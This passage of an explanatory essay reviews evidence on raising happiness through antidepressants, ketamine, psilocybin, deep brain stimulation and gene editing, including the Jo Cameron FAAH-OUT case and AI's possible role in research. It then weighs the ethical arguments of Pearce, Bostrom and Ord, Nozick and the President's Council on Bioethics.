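The most common antidepressants slow the removal of serotonin, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between nerve cells. It is unclear why this helps depressed people, since serotonin rises within hours but mood improves over weeks. Cipriani and colleagues (2018) combined 522 trials of 21 antidepressants and found an average benefit over placebo of about 0.3 SD. The trials typically lasted eight weeks.

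Lewis and colleagues (2021) followed 478 British patients for a year. All had taken antidepressants for at least nine months and felt well enough to consider stopping. Half switched gradually to placebo, and 56% of them relapsed within the year, compared with 39% of those who kept taking the drug. So staying well often depends on continuing the drug, though many patients relapse even if they do.

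Ketamine works much faster. It blocks a receptor for glutamate, another chemical messenger. In a trial by Murrough and colleagues (2013), 64% of patients whose depression had resisted other treatments had improved substantially a day after one infusion, against 28% of those given a sedative instead. A single dose usually wears off within a week or two, so patients need repeated treatment to stay well.

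Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, may provide longer relief from fewer doses. It stimulates a type of serotonin receptor and causes several hours of altered perception. The company Compass Pathways has run two large trials in people with treatment-resistant depression, which is depression that earlier treatments failed to relieve. Both trials measure depression on a scale from 0 to 60, where higher scores are worse.

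The first trial covered 32 American sites (HCPLive, 2025). Six weeks after a single 25 mg dose, depression scores had fallen by 3.6 points more than after placebo (95% interval 1.5 to 5.7; Psychiatric Times, 2025). The second trial gave 581 people two doses of either 25, 10 or 1 mg, three weeks apart (Becker's Behavioral Health, *Psilocybin drug hits 39% response rate in phase 3 depression trial*). The 25 mg group improved by 3.8 points more than the 1 mg group, whose dose was too small to have much effect (Kuntz, 2026).

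These gaps are real but modest on a 60-point scale, and patients' hopes may have widened them. Someone who hallucinates for an afternoon knows they received the drug, and someone who doesn't may be disappointed.

Kuntz (2026), in *New 6-Month Data From Second Phase 3 Trial Confirms Rapid Effect*, reports that 39% of the 25 mg group had improved by at least a quarter at six weeks and that their improvement lasted until week 26. Depression trials usually count a response only when symptoms improve by at least half. A patient whose score fell from 32 to 24 would qualify here but still have moderate depression. Some people on 1 mg would also have improved that much, so the 39% does not measure the drug's effect.

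*New 52-Week Topline Open-Label Data from Phase 3 COMP005 Trial* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that participants in the first trial who took a further 25 mg dose were about 13 points below their starting scores after a year. By then everyone knew what they were taking and there was no placebo group, so the 13-point drop includes the effects of natural recovery, expectation and staff attention.

Serious side effects were about as common on 25 mg (5.7%) as on 1 mg (6.3%). Compass completed its application for American approval in November 2026 (Kuntz, 2026, *NDA Submission Complete*). The company hopes to launch in the first half of 2027, but the review could take longer because the regulator has shelved its fast-track scheme, according to a report linked in Psychiatric Times' *Looking Forward At COMP360 Psilocybin* (2026).

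### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation is the most invasive treatment for depression in current trials. Surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator under the collarbone, which sends current continuously or at intervals. The most common target is the subcallosal cingulate, a small region deep in the middle of the brain. According to *Opportunities and challenges for the use of deep brain stimulation*, this region is targeted because it becomes more active when healthy people feel sad, it is overactive in depression, and antidepressant treatment reduces its activity.

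In the first pilot, in 2005, four of six patients with treatment-resistant depression improved and stayed better. The researchers added 14 more patients and followed the group for up to six years, at the end of which 55% were responding. These patients had been ill for years without relief, so it would be surprising if that many had recovered on their own.

Controlled trials did not confirm the benefit, however. The *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, a treatment guideline, describes a trial in which patients with the current switched on did not differ after six months from patients with it switched off. Researchers halted trials of several brain targets. *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression* (Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg, 2025) still calls the treatment effective, citing a meta-analysis in which half of 275 patients responded in the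 long term.

These results could be reconciled if the treatment works slowly. According to *Deep Brain Stimulation in Treatment-Resistant Psychiatric Disorders*, it takes about 21 months for half of patients to respond, so six months may be too short for a fair test. The review also found that response rates followed much the same course in the active and sham groups, as they would if surgery, intensive care and time caused most of the improvement. The best evidence that the stimulation itself helps comes from a few patients whose depression returned when the battery ran down and lifted after doctors replaced it, though this evidence is weaker if the patients knew the battery had failed.

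Two trials could settle the question. TRANSCEND is testing stimulation of the subcallosal cingulate in the United States, and FORESEE III is testing a different target in Europe. No regulator has yet approved the treatment for depression.

### Tolerance and withdrawal

Heroin gives pleasure but not lasting happiness. Tolerance is the weakening of a drug's effect with repeated use, and withdrawal is the unpleasant period after stopping. Both arise because the body counteracts the drug, much as opponent-process theory describes it counteracting feelings in general. With opioids, nerve cells become less responsive to the drug, and they stay less responsive to the body's own opioids for some time after the drug has gone.

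Suppose a drug lifts mood by 2 points at first, and the body eventually offsets three quarters of that, leaving a lasting gain of 0.5 points. When the person stops, the drug's 2 points vanish at once but the offset of 1.5 remains, so they drop to 1.5 points below their usual level until their body readjusts. A lasting gain of 2 points would take a drug four times as strong, with an initial effect of 8 points. Someone who stopped taking it would drop to 6 points below their usual level, so a person who normally rates their life at 7 would fall to 1.

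The treatments for depression seem to behave differently. The benefits of deep brain stimulation tend to grow over the years. *Long-term outcomes of nucleus accumbens/anterior limb of the internal capsule* covers 30 patients who received it for obsessive-compulsive disorder and were followed for 3 to 21 years. Of the 15 who were responding after one year, 14 were still responding at the last check. There was no control group, but the result is hard to reconcile with rapid tolerance. Patients do depend on the stimulation, since some depressed patients relapsed without it, but this is more like a diabetic's need for insulin than an addict's need for a rising dose.

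Psilocybin trials avoid the problem another way, by spacing doses weeks or months apart. People who take the drug daily stop responding within days. In the second Compass trial, nearly 30% of those who had responded by week six went into remission after a further treatment, so the later dose apparently still worked.

The difference may arise because the brain resists being pushed above its normal range of mood but not being helped back into it. That would fit Cummins's theory that the mind keeps mood near a set point. It would also mean that we could learn little from success in treating depression about raising the mood of people who are well.

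### Lifting people who are already well

Few researchers have tried to make healthy people happier with drugs. Knutson and colleagues (1998) gave 51 healthy volunteers an antidepressant or a placebo for four weeks. The drug reduced hostility and other unpleasant feelings but left pleasant ones unchanged, the same pattern Yesil reports for chatbots. Four weeks is too short to show whether that small gain would last.

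Surgeons do not implant electrodes in healthy people, but *How Happy Is Too Happy?* (Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, 2012) describes a man who received deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. As his doctors raised the voltage, he felt happier, until the happiness overwhelmed him. He asked for a setting a little higher than his treatment required, and they refused. Stimulation can therefore raise mood above what treatment calls for, at least briefly, but nobody knows whether he would have adapted to it.

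Runia, Mol and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep brain stimulation improves symptoms across all dimensions in treatment-resistant depression* that patients improved in every group of symptoms, including anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure. Electrodes can therefore restore pleasure as well as reduce distress, but restoring a lost ability to feel pleasure is different from increasing a normal one.

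A better reason to think a higher baseline is possible is that some people are cheerful for most of their lives without tolerance, withdrawal or a rising dose of anything. Whatever keeps them cheerful, human brains can sustain it for decades. The difficulty is identifying it and producing it in other people.

### The case of Jo Cameron

Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, came to researchers' attention at 66, when she needed no painkillers after hand surgery that most patients find very painful. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient*, the 2019 report of her case, describes a lifetime of painless cuts and burns that healed quickly. She also reported very little anxiety.

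The researchers found that she had a common variant of *FAAH*, a gene for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also had a tiny deletion in a neighbouring stretch of DNA that they named *FAAH-OUT*. Her blood contained much more anandamide than that of people with only the common variant, which suggests that the variant alone does not explain her high level.

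Cameron has lived into old age with a calm that no drug reliably provides, so her case is evidence that a large, stable shift in temperament is biologically possible. It also suggests the FAAH enzyme as a drug target. Pfizer tested a drug that blocked FAAH almost completely in people with painful osteoarthritis. The drug raised anandamide but relieved pain no better than placebo. In 2016 a volunteer in France died in a trial of another FAAH blocker, probably because the drug also affected other enzymes.

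One reason for the disappointment may be that the deletion does more than raise anandamide. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* reports that many other genes are more or less active than usual in cells from the same patient. One gene that is more active than usual helps build a receptor that quietens nerve cells, and mice without that receptor are more anxious. Another, which is less active than usual, makes a protein that removes the body's natural opioids. A drug that copied only one of these changes might miss most of the effect.

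The condition also has drawbacks. Pain makes people pull their hand off a hot stove, and Cameron has often burned herself without noticing. Her joints had worn badly without hurting, so doctors found the damage late. She also described memory lapses, such as losing a word mid-sentence. Nobody can tell from one person whether these drawbacks can be separated from the benefits, or whether her genes explain all of her good humour.

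### Why editing many genes is hard

Most people's temperament does not depend on one powerful variant. The 304 genetic signals linked to well-being explain about 1% of the differences between people, and a rough calculation shows what that implies for gene editing. Suppose the 304 variants all have equal effects, that each favourable version makes up half of the copies in the population, and that happiness has a standard deviation of 2 points. The variance of happiness is then 4, and the variants account for 0.04 of it. Everyone has two copies of each variant, so each adds 0.5*a*² to the variance, where *a* is the gain from one favourable copy:

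304 × 0.5 × *a*² = 0.04, so *a* ≈ 0.016 points

Editing one copy would raise happiness by less than 0.02 points. Ten edits would add 0.16 points, and adding a full point would take about 62.

The average person has 304 of the 608 possible favourable copies. If the effects simply added up, changing the other 304 would add 4.9 points, which is more than the gap between Sierra Leone and Finland. But almost everyone has between about 270 and 340, so nobody has observed a genome like the edited one. The effects might stop adding up long before all 608 copies were favourable, especially if happiness depends partly on combinations of genes, as Lykken thought.

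The calculation also assumes that researchers know which letters of DNA to change. A genome-wide study usually identifies a marker that people inherit together with the variant that matters, and editing the marker would do nothing. The same variants may also affect other traits, so each of the dozens of edits could cause some unrelated harm, for a gain of a sixtieth of a point. In an adult, the editing tool would have to reach a large share of the relevant brain cells. Editing an embryo avoids that problem, but parents would wait decades to learn whether it had worked.

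### What AI could add

Amodei expects AI to overcome obstacles like these. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* covers neuroscience and mental health as one of five areas (EDRM, *Dario Amodei’s Essay on AI, ‘Machines of Loving Grace’*, 2024). He argues that AI systems more capable than Nobel laureates could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, which could be enough to cure or prevent most mental illness. He also expects AI to help with ordinary troubles such as irritability and fear of change. He thinks people's baseline experience could become much better, with more frequent moments of joy, love and peace, which amounts to a forecast that AI will raise set points.

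AI's record in psychiatric drugs is short. A machine-learning system found ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug, by comparing how mice behave on new compounds and on known medicines. In 2023 the drug failed to beat placebo in two large trials, in which patients on placebo improved unusually much. Current AI is far more capable than that system, so the failure is weak evidence about what a current model could design. In neurotechnology, TRANSCEND and FORESEE III are testing brain targets that doctors chose well before today's models existed. Among AI mental health treatments, chatbots have the most trial evidence, and their effects so far are small.

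AI could help most by working out which changes in the brain produce lasting good moods. Ganguli (2026) proposes using AI to build digital twins of the brain, models detailed enough for researchers to test what causes what and how to control it. A good twin might show which of the changes in Cameron's cells keep her calm, or whether the brain will later counteract a drug that lifts mood.

Testing would still take time. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and stronger drugs can indeed be tested in smaller trials. A trial needs about 180 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of 0.3 SD, but only about 16 to detect an effect of 1 SD. A stronger drug does not shorten the follow-up, however. To learn whether people are still happier after ten years, researchers have to wait ten years or find an early sign that reliably predicts the result. A digital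 twin might provide that sign, but building one would first require long records of people whose moods rose and stayed higher, and trials of baseline interventions have collected very few.

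## The ethics of raising happiness by changing minds

Suppose AI helped researchers find a safe way to permanently raise a healthy person's baseline happiness. Trials could show that it worked, but not whether people should use it or whether it would be right for parents to choose it for their children.

### Pearce's gradients of well-being

David Pearce has argued since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that we should use biotechnology to abolish suffering in humans and other animals. In the talks published as HedWeb's *The Abolitionist Project* (2007), he considers several ways to do this. Electrodes in the brain's reward centres could keep people in constant bliss, but he rejects them as a general solution because people who always feel equally wonderful have no reason to respond to anything, including their children. He thinks drugs would be more flexible, and that users of the ideal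 drug would settle on a stable dose, as nicotine users do. But he doubts that even committed abolitionists would drug every child from birth, so he prefers genetic change. His model is the small minority of people whom psychiatrists call hyperthymic. They are cheerful almost all the time, yet energetic, productive and happier on some days than others.

Pearce calls these differences gradients of well-being, and his plan depends on keeping them. Suppose a man's feelings run from −4 on a terrible day to 6 on a wonderful one, where 0 is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If every feeling were raised by 10, the range would be 6 to 16. His wedding would still feel better than a traffic jam by as much as before, but nothing would feel bad. Pearce thinks that the differences, not the absolute level, guide behaviour, so someone who preferred Mozart to Beethoven would go on preferring Mozart.

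Pearce's moral argument starts from what agony is like. When someone catches their hand in a door, the pain takes priority over everything else. No person or moment has special status in physics, so Pearce concludes that anyone's agony deserves the priority we would give our own. This is a good argument for relieving agony, but it offers little guidance to a woman with a baseline of 7 who wonders whether she should be at 9. Pearce accepts that making people extremely happy is less urgent than ending suffering.

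### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would be worth doing if AI brought about a "solved world", in which no practical purpose requires human effort and people can change human nature as they please. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compares necessities such as earning the rent to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape, and suggests that people might become contented blobs without such necessities.

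Bostrom answers by adding values one at a time. He begins with pleasure, which he thinks may be the most important single value, though intellectually the least interesting. He then adds "experience texture", which means taking pleasure in something worthwhile, such as beauty or an understanding of the truth. His third value is artificial purpose. People in a solved world could set themselves goals that rule out asking an AI, just as golfers choose to use a club when they could carry the ball to the hole. The Independent describes a further value, "sociocultural entanglement", with the example of making a gift by hand for someone you love.

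None of this depends on the hedonic treadmill. In Bostrom's world, people choose their own happiness baselines, so the question is what else they would need for a good life. He says he isn't advocating this future, and that some present values might not survive in it. He also suspects that people who look down on pure pleasure would change their minds if they could try what advanced technology might offer. They probably would, but this proves little, since many people also change their minds about heroin after trying it.

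### What the case needs from the science

Pearce gives the treadmill and the genetic set point as a single reason for biotechnology, but Reductholism points out that they support different steps of his argument.

The claim that nothing else will work depends on a strong hedonic treadmill. Pearce says that even eternal youth and unlimited wealth would leave people, on average, not much better off than hunter-gatherers. In an essay for Sentient Developments, he adds that people have tried non-biological methods for thousands of years and that these failed because of the treadmill. The evidence is against the strong version of this claim. Swedish lottery winners were still more satisfied many years later, many unemployed people do not adapt, and immigrants' happiness moves most of the way towards that of their new country. Pearce also says that people are no unhappier six months after an accident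 that paralyses them, but the study behind this popular belief found the victims much less happy than the controls. He also cites suicide rates, but these are a poor guide to average happiness because they reflect the most desperate people and how easily they can obtain the means.

Pearce can still argue that better circumstances do little for the moods of people who are already doing well, but not that social reform is futile. In Australia, comfortable people's moods returned to normal within two years of every good event. At the rate found among Swedish lottery winners, a tenfold rise in income would add only about 0.7 points of happiness.

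Heritability matters less to the case for genetic engineering than Pearce suggests, though genes do account for much of the stable difference in happiness between people. A genetic cause doesn't require a genetic remedy, just as glasses correct inherited short sight, and editing genes might raise someone's mood even if their upbringing had lowered it. But genetic engineering does need good targets, and hundreds of known variants together explain only about 1% of the differences in well-being. Reductholism suggests that the same variant might also have opposite effects in different cultures. Its example is a serotonin gene, and findings about single genes of this kind have often failed to replicate, so this is a reason for caution and not yet an established problem.

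Adaptation must also keep working after the set point is raised, or people's feelings would stop responding to new events. But it must not undo the increase. Naturally cheerful people show that a brain can combine a high baseline with normal responses. Nobody knows whether an adult brain would keep an artificially raised baseline or counteract the increase, as it counteracts the effects of opioids.

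The argument for curing agony does not depend on the hedonic treadmill or a happiness set point. Even if wealth made everybody permanently happier, some people would still be in unbearable pain, and there would be a strong reason to cure it.

### Authenticity

Robert Nozick introduced the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). People inside it would believe their experiences were real. He expected most of us to refuse to plug in, because we want to do things rather than just feel as if we had done them, be a certain sort of person, and be in contact with reality. If those are good reasons to refuse, hedonism is mistaken.

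People may refuse the machine partly because they are attached to the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) told students that they were already in the machine and asked whether they wanted to leave. Only about half did, and when he added that their real life was in a prison, 87% chose to stay. If contact with reality mattered more than anything else, nearly all of them should have left. But the half who chose to leave gave up a pleasant life for an unknown one, so many people do care about reality for its own sake.

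The experience machine is a much better objection to constant bliss than to a higher baseline. A cheerful person still has a real job, real friends and real bereavements. Qualia Computing's *Low-Dose Ibogaine for Hedonic Tone Augmentation* quotes Pearce making a similar distinction. He says undifferentiated bliss puts people off because they expect to lose themselves in it, but even a large change in someone's set point need not have that effect.

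The President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, made a subtler objection in *Beyond Therapy* (2003). It discussed Sally, a patient of the psychiatrist Peter Kramer. At 41, she was painfully timid and had been stuck in the same job for eighteen years. On the antidepressant Prozac she negotiated a promotion, started dating and got married, and she refused Kramer's suggestion of a break from the drug. The Council did not think her happiness was false, since it came from her husband and her work. It contrasted her with a man who proposes to a stranger while high on Ecstasy, whose feelings have nothing to do with the woman. But it asked whom Sally's husband had married, and whether they would still love each other if she stopped taking Prozac.

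Sally's own answer was that the drug had let her real personality emerge. Nobody else is in a better position to judge, though a drug that changes how people feel about themselves may also change how they judge its effects. The Council's question about her husband could also apply to someone whom religion, therapy or a happy first marriage had transformed. The drug differs in that she might have to keep taking it, which is a reason to worry more about supply and side effects than about authenticity.

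### Happiness that no longer fits

The Council also feared that people on mood-brightening drugs would stop responding properly to their lives. Its example was St Augustine, who held back his tears when his mother died and was troubled by the strength of his grief. A drug might have spared him some misery, but the Council thought that if he had suffered less than he should, he would have given her death less significance than it deserved.

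Gregory supports part of this objection. He thinks good circumstances merit happiness and bad ones merit unhappiness. His example is a prisoner facing torture and certain death. In Pearce's future, that prisoner would only feel less wonderful than usual. Most people would think something had gone wrong with him, even if he was glad to feel that way.

The objection is much weaker against a modest rise. People in similar circumstances have very different baselines, and Cummins and colleagues put the normal range of set points from 71 to 90 on a scale up to 100. If only one level of cheerfulness fitted an ordinary comfortable life, most people would already be too cheerful or too gloomy for it. Nobody asks naturally cheerful people to take a drug to make their mood more appropriate. Their mood seems appropriate as long as they are sad at funerals and pleased at weddings, and a person whose baseline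 rises from 6 to 8 can still be both.

### The uses of feeling bad

In *If It Were Possible to Abolish Suffering, Should We Do It?* (Pearce and Bastian, 2020), the psychologist Brock Bastian argues that pain, fear and anxiety are alarms that keep people away from dangers such as hot stoves and untrustworthy strangers. He doubts that a dip in pleasure would do this as well as sudden pain. He adds that happiness depends on contrast, so people who had never felt bad would take their bliss for granted.

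Pearce replies that some people already live almost entirely above zero and function well, and that people with lifelong depression suffer horribly without any happiness to compare their suffering with. The second point largely answers the worry about contrast. Bastian has the stronger argument about alarms, because cheerful people can still feel pain, and Jo Cameron's burns show the danger of barely feeling it. In an interview with io9, Pearce suggests that parents could select embryos with "low pain" variants of the gene *SCN9A*, but he thinks abolishing pain altogether would be imprudent for now.

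The goal of abolishing all suffering faces a dilemma. If a burnt hand feels bad enough to make someone pull away at once, that feeling seems to count as suffering. If the feeling is milder, it may not protect them. Pearce would say that a drop in how good someone feels protects them, whatever level it starts from or ends at. This may be true, but nobody has tested it on a person who cannot feel pain at all.

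Rayo and Becker's model suggests another difficulty. Suppose that someone can distinguish 100 levels of feeling, half of them unpleasant. Removing the unpleasant half leaves 50 levels to cover everything from a burn to a wedding, so the person would stop noticing some differences. Pearce's plan therefore requires people who never feel bad and can also feel much better than anyone does now. He does propose enlarging the reward system, but that is far more ambitious than copying people who are naturally cheerful.

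Some bad feelings protect other people. *Beyond Therapy* describes an experiment with propranolol, a heart drug that weakens emotional memories. People who took it found an upsetting story very sad at the time, but two weeks later they remembered it no better than others remembered a dull one. The Council worried that a criminal could use such a drug to dull the memory of his victims, or a soldier could take it before killing. Pearce wants to keep the function of guilt without its unpleasantness, and to increase people's capacity for empathy. But pleasant guilt might not deter anyone. That risk is a good reason to control drugs that target guilt, but a weak reason to deny relief to people who blame themselves for things they did not do.

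The remaining worry, raised by the Council, is that fully contented people would see no reason to improve themselves or the world. Pearce replies that low mood saps motivation, and that depressed people tend to give up while hyperthymic people do more. The model of aspirations supports his view. In that model, happiness is s + β(c − a), where s is the set point, so raising s by 2 adds 2 points of happiness whatever a person chooses. Earning more or making a friend would bring as much extra happiness as before.

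A higher happiness baseline is unlikely to make people lazy if it moves them from 5 to 7 out of 10, but it could if it moves them from 8 to 10 without raising the maximum. Someone whose good days already reach 9.5 has only half a point left to gain, and might reasonably not bother to pursue it.

### The reversal test

Many people who object to raising happiness would also object to lowering it. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) treat this pattern as a possible sign of status quo bias, an unjustified preference for things as they are. Surveys illustrate the bias among Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a reliable supply at higher rates and others a less reliable one at lower rates. In both groups, about 60% preferred what they already had and about 6% preferred what the other group had.

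The test applies to any proposal to change something that comes in degrees. People who think an increase and a decrease would both have bad consequences have to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Bostrom and Ord mainly discuss intelligence, but they say the test also works for emotional well-being.

A woman with a baseline happiness of 7 might refuse a treatment that would raise it to 8 because she thinks discontent makes her work harder and sympathise more with others. If her doctor then offers to lower her baseline to 6, her reasoning implies that accepting would make her even more hard-working and sympathetic. If she refuses this too, she must think 7 is better than the levels on either side. That would be a remarkable coincidence, since her baseline is largely due to genes and luck, and a neighbour at 8 might think the same about 8.

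Some answers do pass the test. If the woman says that she wants to remain the person she is, a change in either direction would count against that. Bostrom and Ord discuss this reply and others:

- Evolution may have found the best level. But natural selection favours reproduction and not happiness, and it shaped people for a different environment.
- Changing may be costly. She and her husband would have to get used to her new temperament, but the cost comes once and the benefit lasts.
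- The change may be risky. Unexpected results can also be good, so risk is a reason to refuse only if the likely harms outweigh the likely benefits.
- She might become a different person. Children also change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks it would be better for them not to.

Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test to address these replies together. In a version adapted to happiness, a chemical in the water lowers everybody's baseline from 7 to 6, and nobody can remove it. Doctors offer a permanent gene therapy that adds a point, which brings people back to 7. Years later, the chemical disappears by itself, and baselines start to rise to 8. Hardly anyone would say the government should put the chemical back in the water to keep people at 7. But if it is good to let people reach 8 this way, it is hard to explain why it would be bad to raise them to 8 now.

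The argument is less convincing for a daily pill. When the chemical disappeared, people could return to 7 by stopping the pill, and a person who cared about living without drugs could consistently do so. The test also does not support Pearce's larger ambitions. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that it is less conclusive about very large changes, because the best level is more likely to lie within a wide range than a narrow one. They also set aside moral limits that do not depend on consequences, such as the need for consent.

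### Choosing for children

Pearce argues that all reproduction is a genetic experiment to which no child consents. He says that people already influence a child's genes when they choose a partner, so parents who used genetic screening would simply be choosing more responsibly. He expects most of them to want happy children, partly because such children are more fun to raise.

The comparison with ordinary reproduction is only partly convincing. Parents make decisions for children who can't consent, but we judge those decisions by what the parents could reasonably know about the risks. In slides on HedWeb, Pearce proposes large controlled trials of babies whose *FAAH* and *FAAH-OUT* genes scientists have edited to resemble Cameron's. Cameron is only one woman, and she has had burns, worn joints and memory lapses. A child in the trial could not withdraw and might pass the edits on to their own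 children. Vaccinating a baby without consent is different because it protects against a known danger.

Unlike editing, which changes a particular embryo, selecting among embryos decides which of several possible children is born. The chosen child can hardly complain, since they would not otherwise exist, so the objection has to be about parents' attitudes or the effects on society. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas sees genetic intervention as a kind of tyranny of the living over the unborn, and Michael Sandel thinks parents should be open to what they did not choose. Bostrom and Ord ask such critics whether parents should have less influence than they do now. Sandel seems to think they should, so his view may well pass the reversal test.

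In 2025 the American firms Nucleus Genomics and Herasight began to offer embryo screening with predictions of IQ and height as well as disease. Late that year, the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded that screening embryos with polygenic scores was not ready for clinical use.

Selecting embryos for happiness would probably raise it very little. If happiness has a standard deviation of 2 points and a genetic score explains 1% of its variance, the score has a standard deviation of 0.2 points in the population. Embryos from the same parents differ less, by a factor of √2, which leaves 0.14. The best of five embryos is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the family's mean, so choosing it would add 1.16 × 0.14, or about 0.16 points. If happiness is 36% heritable, even a perfect score would add only about one point. Parents who paid for this today would take on the expense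 and strain of IVF for an improvement too small to notice.

Embryo editing could in principle do more. Peter Visscher and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Nature* that changing a small number of variants could greatly reduce a person's risk of several diseases, including major depression. In a commentary in the same journal, Shai Carmi, Henry Greely and Kevin Mitchell called editing embryos to prevent disease unsafe and unproven. The calculation assumes that researchers know which variants cause the disease, but they mostly do not know which ones affect mood.

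### Unequal access

Pearce expects that only the rich will be able to afford the technology at first, but not for long. Radio took about fifty years to spread around the world, television about twenty, and mobile phones much less. Drugs may well follow that pattern when their patents expire. IVF and brain surgery take hours of skilled work for each patient, so they probably won't spread that way until machines do the work.

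A gain in mood is also less competitive than a gain in income. Pearce points out that a 25% pay rise may disappoint someone whose colleagues got 50%, but a better mood is good however other people feel. This is mostly right, though cheerful people may find it easier to get jobs and partners, which would be a gain at others' expense.

Bostrom and Ord would ask anyone who objects to making the wealthy happier whether the world would improve if the wealthy became less happy. If it would not, the objection seems odd. They compare the case to expensive AIDS drugs, which nobody wanted to ban just because some patients could not get them, and they suggest providing enhancements through public health care. But they admit that this test has a gap. Someone who cares about equality has a good reason to leave an average person's well-being alone, because raising or lowering it would make society less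 equal.

Happiness is already unfairly distributed. If genetic differences alone produce a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in happiness, some people start life with a large disadvantage they did nothing to deserve. A treatment would reduce this inequality if public health services offered it first to people with low baselines, but would probably increase it if sold to the highest bidder.

### Contentment as a means of control

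In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, the government keeps people docile with a drug called soma. Even without a dictatorship, an employer could offer mood treatment to overworked staff instead of hiring more people, or a government could offer it to workers whom AI had displaced instead of giving them an income. The Indian women whom Nussbaum describes demanded clean water after they became discontented. If a drug had kept them content, they might still have had dirty water.

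The Council also feared that if enough workers took mood-brightening drugs to seem keen and confident, others would have to take them to compete, even if nobody intended this. It worried too that people who could feel calm on demand might lose interest in public life.

Pearce replies that his gradients would preserve discontent in a milder form, and that misery is a poor source of rebellion because long periods of low mood make people helpless. He is partly right. A naturally cheerful woman can still be furious about her water supply, and may have more energy to complain. But his reply assumes that the people who design the treatment want to preserve discontent, and a firm or government that wanted obedience would choose a different drug or a higher dose.

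This is the most serious objection to mass use, because it would hold even if the treatment were safe and pleasant. Mass use would also make happiness surveys nearly useless as a check on governments. A fall in the national average is a warning when people's answers depend partly on their circumstances, but a government that could raise the average with a pill could ignore those circumstances.

### Reversible and heritable changes

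The objections are weakest when an adult chooses a treatment for themselves and can stop it. They can consent, they bear most of the risk, and they can judge questions of authenticity for themselves. Stopping may still be hard, because some drugs cause withdrawal and the person deciding whether to continue is already under the treatment's influence. A sensible precaution would be for users to write down beforehand what would make them stop, and to name someone who would tell them if it happened.

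The two sides disagree about which adults should be able to raise their mood. The Council wanted doctors to use mood drugs sparingly, for people who need help to respond to life normally, and to keep diagnostic standards strict so that ordinary sadness was not treated as an illness. Pearce would let healthy people raise their mood as well, so long as it still responded to events. The Council's rule guards against overuse, but it gives a healthy person with a baseline of 5 no good reason to stay there.

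Governments have begun to write rules for brain technology. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for explicit consent, advises against non-medical use in children, and warns employers against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity. In the United States, Colorado and California passed laws protecting neural data, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026. These laws mainly concern information that devices read from the brain. A worker whose employer expected her to use a mood implant would need a different protection, the right to refuse or stop without losing her job.

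People disagree about whether to start making heritable changes at all. In May 2025, three international bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing. Pearce wants trials now, and then wants all prospective parents to be offered screening, counselling and editing. He rightly argues that the risks are reasons for more research, but much of it could involve adults who can consent. A drug that copied the effects of Cameron's genes would show whether people can have the calm without the burns and memory lapses, and a volunteer who disliked the result could stop taking it.

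Treating a whole population has a further drawback, even if everyone agrees to it. If the treatment slowly made people less careful or less attached to each other, they might not notice, because it would also have affected how they felt about the loss. Researchers could detect such an effect by comparing treated and untreated people, but only while many people remain untreated.
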